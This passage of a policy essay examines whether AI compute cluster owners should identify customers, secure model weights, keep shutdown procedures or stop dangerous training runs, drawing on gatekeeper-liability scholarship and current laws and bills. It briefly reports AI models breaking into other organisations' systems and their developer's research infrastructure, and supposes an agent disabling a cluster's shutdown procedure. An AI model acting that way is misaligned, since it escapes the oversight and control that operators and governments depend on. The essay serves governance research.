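If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave can require it to cover third-party claims but can't end the contract for that reason. If an OpenAI agent began attacking a hospital from these servers, AWS's standard terms would let an owner disconnect it immediately, but CoreWeave would apparently have to wait for a request from OpenAI or a legal order.

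Owners may also withdraw machines for commercial reasons. Elon Musk wrote in May 2026 that SpaceX might need its Colossus cluster back from Anthropic "if compute gets super tight", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The contract's 90-day notice period would give Anthropic time to finish or move a run, so giving notice would not stop a dangerous one.

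### Who decides that a run is dangerous

A law could let the owner decide whether to refuse a customer or stop a training run, and protect it from damages if it had reasonable grounds. The owner could then act within minutes, but it would be judging from bills, power draw and network traffic, which don't show what a model can do. CoreWeave has also promised OpenAI that it will compile only the statistics about the service that it needs for its own work, such as capacity use and security events.

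Fast decisions can also be wrong. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications, during an automated sweep against abuse such as cryptocurrency mining. Google restored the account within nine minutes, but Railway needed about eight hours to recover fully, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*. Services that Railway ran on other clouds also failed because they depended on a component at Google. Railway complained that nobody at Google engaged with it for nearly an hour. Railway was not training a large model, and a developer training one might have recovered sooner if it had good checkpoints.

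If the owner alone decides whether to stop a training run, the developer's first appeal would be to that same owner. The developer could sue, but a court might take weeks to rule. Under terms like those of AWS, the developer would bear most of the cost of a wrongful stop. If the law made the owner pay instead, wrongly stopping a run on 100,000 chips for a week would cost the owner $89 million in refunded rent alone, so it would probably hesitate to stop any run.

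Under a second design, a regulator decides and the owner carries out the order. Officials could demand test results from the developer and use intelligence that no owner has. They could also choose a milder measure, such as limiting the customer's machines while they investigate. Going through a regulator would be slower, but a delay of a few days rarely matters in a training run that lasts months. A theft can be over within an hour, so owners would still need the right to act alone in security emergencies.

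To allow for appeals, a law could let officials order a stop for a few days and require a court's approval for anything longer. CoreWeave would already have to notify OpenAI immediately, help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order if OpenAI wished, and resume service as soon as possible. OpenAI would owe no fees for the suspended service unless OpenAI's own breach of contract was the sole cause. So even if the officials were wrong, CoreWeave would lose the fees and OpenAI would lose time. Making the government compensate both companies for a wrongful order would give officials a reason to be careful.

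It is unclear which American agency could now issue a binding order to stop a training run. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill for narrowly defined government intervention, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

The third design requires owners only to keep a working means of shutdown, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. An owner would need to know which machines each customer uses, keep someone on duty who can disconnect them, and test the procedure. CoreWeave could run such a test during planned maintenance, for which it must give OpenAI at least five business days' notice. A one-hour test on 100,000 chips would cost about $530,000 in computing time, not counting the time to restart.

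This duty is cheap and hard to object to, but it doesn't settle who judges the danger, who hears an appeal or who pays for a mistake. Without rules on these questions, the companies and officials would have to argue about them during an emergency. The duty would still be useful if the developer itself wanted to stop, for example because it had lost control of its own systems. It could then ask the owner to disconnect the machines, a request that CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already allows for.

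### Who stopped training in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training runs in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. Both developers announced the pauses themselves. There seems to be no public record of a cluster owner stopping a customer's training run because it thought the run was dangerous. Owners and developers keep many of their dealings secret, so such a case could have gone unreported.

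OpenAI stopped some runs and let others continue. A cluster owner who sees only rented servers could hardly have made that choice, which suggests that developers are usually best placed to know what to stop. This is weaker evidence that they will stop when they should, because both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and neither was resisting an outsider who wanted it to stop.

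On 23 November 2026, the US government added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, to its Entity List over concerns that chips might reach unauthorised users. Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything that US export law covers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A cluster owner that can't get new chips or spare parts may eventually have to turn customers away, although the listing didn't require Megaspeed to disconnect anyone.

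### A pause agreed between states

Some researchers want governments to agree to limit or halt large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers agreements ranging from a mild limit on the size of new runs to a complete stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", meaning technical and legal measures that would prevent any run using more than a set amount of computation.

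The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban large training runs and allow medium-sized ones under inspection, to make sure developers use only approved methods. Member states would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They would build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

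Whatever the exact terms, cluster owners would probably do much of the practical work. They would have to refuse runs above the limit, admit inspectors and disconnect a cluster when their government ordered it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to respond to a suspected violation as an open question. It suggests following a first alarm with more costly but more reliable checks, such as sending inspectors or reviewing logs. At a rented cluster, many of those logs would belong to the owner or operator.

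An owner could help its government enforce the agreement against private developers, but other countries couldn't rely on the owner to report its own government. The draft treaty's main threats include countries that never join and secret state-backed projects in member countries. Foreign inspectors would need their own access to the site, and perhaps their own meters.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead longer than its initial lead suggests. The countries can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

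In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to sustain because computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. Suppose a secret run would take 12 months on the hardware available when the pause begins. With four times the computing power, it would take three months, and the other country would have to detect the run, confirm it and respond within that time. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains possible only through month 18.9, though this figure depends on the assumptions and isn't a forecast. An owner's ability to disconnect a cluster in minutes helps little, because detection and diplomacy take much longer. Early reports of new clusters would probably help more.

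Owners also couldn't enforce everything a pause might require. If governments controlled only computing power, developers could still make progress through better data and algorithms, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The paper therefore discusses restricting research, which might mean restricting work on decentralised training because it could undermine verification. Owners would never notice a researcher who needs only a few chips for such work.

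### Conflicts of interest and political pressure

Stopping a large customer could seriously harm an owner's finances. According to separate IBTimes UK reports, Anthropic provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its agreements with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to overlook a warning sign at Anthropic, though it also has a reason to exaggerate one because the two companies compete.

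A regulator could make that judgement instead of the owner. The owner might still be slow to carry out an order, so the law would need to set a deadline and a fine larger than the rent the owner would lose by complying, which is $12.7 million a day for 100,000 chips.

Officials could abuse the power too, for example to punish a developer that had criticised the government. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so officials would need to pressure very few people. Companies may also want to control who gets access. Nvidia reportedly told some cloud companies that they could rent out its chips only to customers it had approved, and some objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia denied only the report's claim that it had put some deals on hold.

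A law could reduce the risk of abuse by defining narrow grounds for stop orders, making them expire quickly and requiring officials to publish their reasons. Supporters can add that governments already have blunter tools, such as the United States' listing of Megaspeed. The Independent Singapore reported that, a day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister said his government was still seeking information from American officials. A narrower power with a right of appeal would be an improvement only if it replaced some use of the blunter tools, because a government that wanted to abuse its power could otherwise use both.

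### Moving away, and attacking the switch

Developers might respond by building their own clusters or renting abroad. Neither is quick enough to continue a run that an owner has just stopped, but over several years a developer could arrange its supply of compute so that no independent owner could stop its runs. Anthropic already leases some chips directly. A law could cover companies that supply their own compute, as Heim and colleagues propose, but officials would then depend on the developer to shut down its own cluster, with no independent company on site to carry out the order except perhaps the landlord or the electricity supplier.

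BIS could require data centres abroad to have a working shutdown procedure before sellers can supply them with chips, much as it now requires sellers to ask about their customers. It would not have this influence over clusters of Chinese-made chips.

A saboteur could also use a mechanism for stopping training runs. The owner's staff can already turn off servers through the management network, so requiring them to keep that ability would add little risk. A remote switch in a government office would add much more, because someone with one stolen login might be able to stop every large cluster in the country. Officials could instead send the owner a signed order, which two employees at the site would verify and carry out. This would take minutes longer, but that delay matters little for a training run that lasts months.

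The owner would also have to keep its customers' AI agents from accessing the shutdown switch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the company's research infrastructure. An agent that similarly got into an owner's management network might disable the shutdown procedure or use it against another customer.

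## Whether duties belong with owners or with developers

The developer chooses which model to train and earns money from it, so a law could hold the developer responsible and place no duties on the cluster owner. Laws on advanced models in California, New York and the EU mostly take this approach. Anyone who wants owners to have duties as well has to explain what those duties would add.

### Kraakman's four conditions

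Legal scholars have long argued about a similar question for accountants, lawyers and banks. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it. By "gatekeepers" he meant private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an auditor does by refusing to sign false accounts. He thought such liability made sense only if:

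- the misconduct is serious and workable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it enough;
- the gatekeeper's own reasons to prevent it are missing or too weak;
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries to go elsewhere;
- the law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

A duty to secure the cluster hardly needs this theory, because the owner would be protecting its own facility rather than policing its customer. The customer can't do this for the owner, and the law often holds companies responsible for careless security anyway. The wrongdoer is a thief or saboteur, possibly a foreign intelligence service that no fine will deter, and the owner has too little reason to spend money on preventing theft. The main doubts are how reliably an owner can keep out the best attackers and how much that would cost.

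An owner that reports a cluster is only describing its own property, so it has no misconduct to detect. Of Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability, only reasonable cost matters much here, and it should be easy to meet because the owner already has the basic facts.

Requiring owners to identify customers fits the theory better, at least for foreign customers. A company that rents chips in Malaysia through a shell company has little to fear from an American court, and the owner has little reason to question a paying customer. A customer turned away by one owner can try another, so the check works only if most owners have to make it. The argument is weaker for a customer like OpenAI, because the government knows where to find it and can ask it directly.

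Requiring owners to check workloads is harder to justify. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation under its law on advanced models, while a very large training run can cost more than $1 billion. Such a fine may not deter much, but the obvious remedy is to raise it. A larger fine wouldn't help if the harm exceeds everything the developer owns, or if the developer expects not to be caught. An owner's measurements could help detect violations because the developer didn't produce them, but they can't show whether a model is dangerous.

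The case for being able to stop a run is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because a later penalty cannot undo it. The owner can stop the machines, and the developer would struggle to find another 100,000 chips quickly. But Kraakman's condition is that the gatekeeper both can and will act, and an owner that loses rent for every day of a stop may not want to. This favours leaving the decision to stop a run to officials.

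Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, sets a stricter test, arguing that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct penalties on wrongdoers, it deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives. He thinks this is very hard to establish, even for the banks and law firms that scholars have studied for decades. There seems to be no such comparison for cluster owners, so meeting the conditions makes a duty plausible but doesn't establish that it is cost-effective.

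### What happened when banks became gatekeepers

The closest working example is the anti-money-laundering rules on which Egan and Heim modelled their scheme for cloud companies. In 2020 GAO studied eleven American banks and found that complying with the rules cost each of the three smallest about 2% of its operating expenses and each of the three largest less than 1%.

People disagree about how much anti-money-laundering rules achieve. Tuch describes them as effective. In GAO's survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, about 72% of staff said they had used banks' reports of suspicious transactions in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the rules worldwide affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times more than they recover.

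Both could be right, since detectives may find the reports useful in thousands of cases while nearly all criminal money gets through. Pol's comparison also leaves out crimes the rules deterred, and nobody knows very accurately how much criminal money there is. Still, the evidence doesn't support copying the bank rules on the assumption that they have largely solved the problem.

A cluster owner would have far fewer customers to examine than a bank does. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up. If a dozen cluster owners each reported on their twenty largest customers every quarter, officials would receive 960 reports a year, which a small office could read in full. But a cluster owner can't see what its customer's model has learned, whereas a bank can see the transaction it is judging.

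Cluster owners may also depend on individual customers much more than banks do. Tuch lists financial dependence on clients among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper regimes. A large bank loses little revenue when it closes a typical account, whereas Anthropic alone provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue. Even banks sometimes ignore misconduct by their customers. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

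Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to extend the bank model to other gatekeepers. These gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion about a client to a regulator. In return, they would be immune from legal action over what they reported, as long as they acted in good faith. Because the threshold for reporting is so low, a gatekeeper would gain less by avoiding knowledge of what its client is doing.

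Tuch's concern about how far the immunity should extend applies to clusters. Suppose an owner reports signs of an intruder in a customer's account but does nothing more, and a week later the intruder copies the model. Broad immunity would give the owner little reason to do more than file the report. If the immunity is narrow, the report could be used as evidence that the owner knew about the intruder, which might discourage owners from looking for intruders. A law could protect the owner from claims that reporting broke the customer's confidence, while leaving it liable for poor security.

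Tuch also suggests that gatekeepers on the same transaction share information, because each may see too little to become suspicious. Sharing would help cluster owners most when a training run is split among several sites, provided competition law allowed it.

### What developer laws require for model weights

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so they might never report a spy who secretly copies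 a model.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also puts its duties on developers.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to withstand. The code's suggested protections for unreleased weights include encryption, confidential computing where appropriate, limits on who can enter data centres, and regular inspections for unauthorised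 people or devices.

A developer that rents its cluster can't do much of this itself, so it would have to persuade the owner to accept the requirements in their contract. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives a large developer good reason to insist. But if the owner refuses, these provisions give the Commission power over the developer, not the owner.

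The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), which Senator Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would do less for security than its title suggests. It would require the developer or other provider of a frontier model to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, rather than by the computation used to train it. A provider that broke the rule would have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

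King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the provider could release the model before the NSA finished testing it. The provider would also not have to fix any problem the NSA found. The bill does not require anyone to secure the weights, though a new board would write "recommendations" on cybersecurity. By the time the NSA got access, the weights would have been on the owner's cluster for weeks or months. If the provider handed over the weights, there would be another copy for the government to protect.

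Section 7 comes closest to covering cluster owners. It applies to American companies that operate "critical enabling infrastructure" and provide it to a federal department or agency. The bill does not define the phrase, but it presumably includes clusters. A government-led process would encourage these companies to adopt best practices against supply-chain attacks. In a pilot lasting at least three years, the NSA would share intelligence with some of them, for example about a foreign service tampering with their hardware. Companies that shared information under this section would be protected from lawsuits over the sharing, but not over the theft itself. This narrow immunity is roughly what would suit cluster owners. However, the bill bars the intelligence-sharing arrangements from setting any standards or requirements.

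King & Spalding doubt that the bill will pass in its current form before this Congress ends. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It would also require large developers to have independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If a developer rents its cluster, the auditor would need the owner's permission to inspect the cluster, or would have to rely on the owner's account of its security.

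S.4656, also before the U.S. Congress, treats the theft of weights as an incident for contractors that develop a frontier model for a particular federal department or provide one to it. A cloud company that sold the department access to someone else's model might count as providing it, but a company that only rented servers to the developer probably would not.

### Can developers supervise owners by contract?

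Regulators often make one company police another. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes American regulations that require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Laws that place duties on developers would work much like this in practice, except that the developer would inspect the company that supplies its machines.

Placing the duties on developers has advantages. The developer knows which of its models are most valuable or dangerous, and can ask for stronger protection for those. One company is responsible for the whole outcome, so it can't easily excuse a theft by blaming its supplier. The developers that SB 53 covers have revenue above $500 million, and many of them can negotiate better terms than a start-up could.

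A developer can enforce a contract only against the company that signed it. If OpenAI wanted more guards at the Abilene data center, it might have to persuade Oracle to ask Crusoe. A regulator with authority over every company at the site could order the extra guards directly.

Van Loo warns that badly designed rules of this kind create an "expansive area of unaccountable authority". A private company enforces public rules through contracts that nobody else can read. The concern applies equally whether an owner suspends a developer or a developer inspects an owner, and it is a reason for lawmakers to set the main terms themselves.

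### When the owner and the developer are the same company

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models on their own clusters, and they account for just over half of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers. If cluster owners had a duty to monitor developers, these three companies would be monitoring themselves.

When one company owns both the cluster and the model, a duty to identify customers does almost nothing. A duty to check workloads does little more, because a company that wanted to hide a training run could also hide its own measurements. The company does have more reason to protect the weights than an owner that only rents out its cluster, because it would bear the developer's loss from a theft as well as the owner's, but it still has little reason to consider the harm to everyone else.

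A duty on such a company can still be useful because it establishes who is responsible. The law could require a named executive to sign the cluster's reports, and a false report would then be an offence in itself. Banks have to appoint a compliance officer for much the same reason. The company would also have to keep usage records. Inspectors could later demand these records, and an employee could compare them with what the company had told the government. These measures make a lie riskier and require more people to take part in it, though they don't amount to an independent check.

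Exempting developers that own their clusters would also reward others for buying clusters to avoid the rules. It would be unfair at shared sites too. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have to check Anthropic's work on some of the machines but not its own researchers' work on the rest.

### When the owner has invested in its customer

Many owners are separate companies from their customers but have financial ties to them. Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025.

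An investment like this gives the owner more reason to prevent theft. In the earlier example of underinvestment, a $50 million measure that cut the chance of a theft by three percentage points was worth only $15 million to an owner that stood to lose $500 million. If the owner holds 27% of the developer, it also bears $540 million of the developer's $2 billion loss, and the measure is worth:

3% × ($500 million + $540 million) ≈ $31 million

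That is twice as much but still not enough to make the owner pay for the measure alone.

The same investment gives the owner less reason to report or stop the developer. If a regulator delays the developer's next model, the owner loses rent and its shares in the developer lose value. An owner with a large stake is therefore likely to protect the model weights better than one with no stake, but to be a worse source of warnings about the developer.

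A January 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers found that developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. It also found that the cloud companies had some rights of consultation and control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. A developer in this position can't easily switch to an owner with better security. Any information the law required the owner to collect would go to a company that may already know a good deal about its customer's plans.

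Lawmakers could ban cluster owners from investing in developers, but that would take funding away from developers, and large customers would still have influence over the owners. A more modest remedy is to make owners declare their stakes in large customers. Officials could then inspect the clusters those customers use more often and give less weight to the owners' reassurances.

### Would the costs favour the largest providers?

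Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, software and staff on call at night. GAO's figures for banks suggest that these costs are a heavier burden for small companies. If a set of duties cost each owner $5 million a year (an invented figure), then at the rent in the SpaceX deal it would take nearly 11% of revenue for an owner with 1,000 H100s, but about 0.1% for an owner with 101,000, roughly the threshold in Biden's executive order.

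The best reply is therefore to set a high threshold. Heim and colleagues expect their rules to have only a limited effect on competition, because they would apply only to providers that can support large-scale AI and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. An owner with 100,000 accelerators is not a small business, even if it is smaller than Amazon.

This reply doesn't help with rules that need a low threshold to work. The BIS rule on remote access, for example, can lead a foreign data centre with as few as 758 H100s to examine its customers closely. Small owners might share an outside service that checks customers, but they would probably still pay proportionately more than large ones. Ownership is already concentrated, so a rule that drove out small owners would make developers even more dependent on the largest ones.

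### Would the work move abroad?

Duties on owners apply to machines in a particular place, so a developer can avoid them by renting machines elsewhere, whereas duties on developers can depend on where the model is offered. The EU's AI Act applies to a company that puts a model on the European market even if it trained the model in Texas. S.5061 would apply before a provider introduces a model into American commerce. A developer that moved its training to another country would still have to comply to serve these customers. This is probably the best argument for regulating developers, though it doesn't hold for a model that the developer uses only internally.

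How many developers would move depends on the duty. Reporting a cluster costs too little to affect where anyone builds. Security could cost much more. If security measures slowed 100,000 H100s by 5%, the loss would be about $230 million a year at the SpaceX rent. By comparison, electricity for the whole cluster would cost about $60 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Companies already choose sites partly for cheap power, so a strict security law in only one country could well influence their choice.

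A developer that left would have to find a country with enough power and chips, and would give up some of its own security. The United States can also attach conditions to the chips it exports, as BIS has done for remote access. Heim and colleagues still think several countries need to adopt the scheme. They also recognise that oversight by American owners might make it harder to sell cloud services abroad, including to foreign governments.

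### Dangerous models on smaller clusters

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner dangerous models could come from clusters too small for any sensible threshold to cover. MIRI's figure, that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, implies a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, but more recent estimates vary enormously.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues individually tested important improvements from 2012 to 2023 on small models. Even after adding other improvements from published research, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. They found that the change to transformers, the design behind today's language models, helped large models far more than small ones. By contrast, Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually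 be 60× per Year* (2025) that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability may be falling much faster than people think.

The table starts with a model that needs 100,000 H100s today and assumes the same training time in every case. The last column gives the time until 758 H100s, the lowest threshold in any of the rules for owners, are enough.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after one year | After two years | Time until 758 are enough |
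|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67,000 | 44,000 | 12 years |
| 2.8-fold | 35,000 | 12,500 | 4.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | 1.2 years |

At the slow rate, a threshold for owners could last most of a decade with occasional changes, but at the fast rate it would be useless for that model within about a year. The slow estimate, by Gundlach and colleagues, isolates improvements in how developers build and train models. Scher's fast estimate covers catching up by any route, which can include better data and learning from the answers of stronger models, so it applies more to imitators than to the first developer to reach a new capability.

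Pilz, Heim and Brown base a reply on this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argue that developers with the largest clusters also benefit from better algorithms, so they will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Duties on the owners of those clusters could then give governments some warning before smaller developers catch up. Based on the figures in the table, that warning period might last from about a year to more than a decade, but it could end as soon as someone steals or releases the weights.

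SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also set their thresholds by the number of computing operations used in training, so efficiency gains weaken them in the same way. S.5061 avoids this by defining models by what they can do. However, officials can apply that definition only once there is a model to test, whereas an owner can count its chips before training begins.
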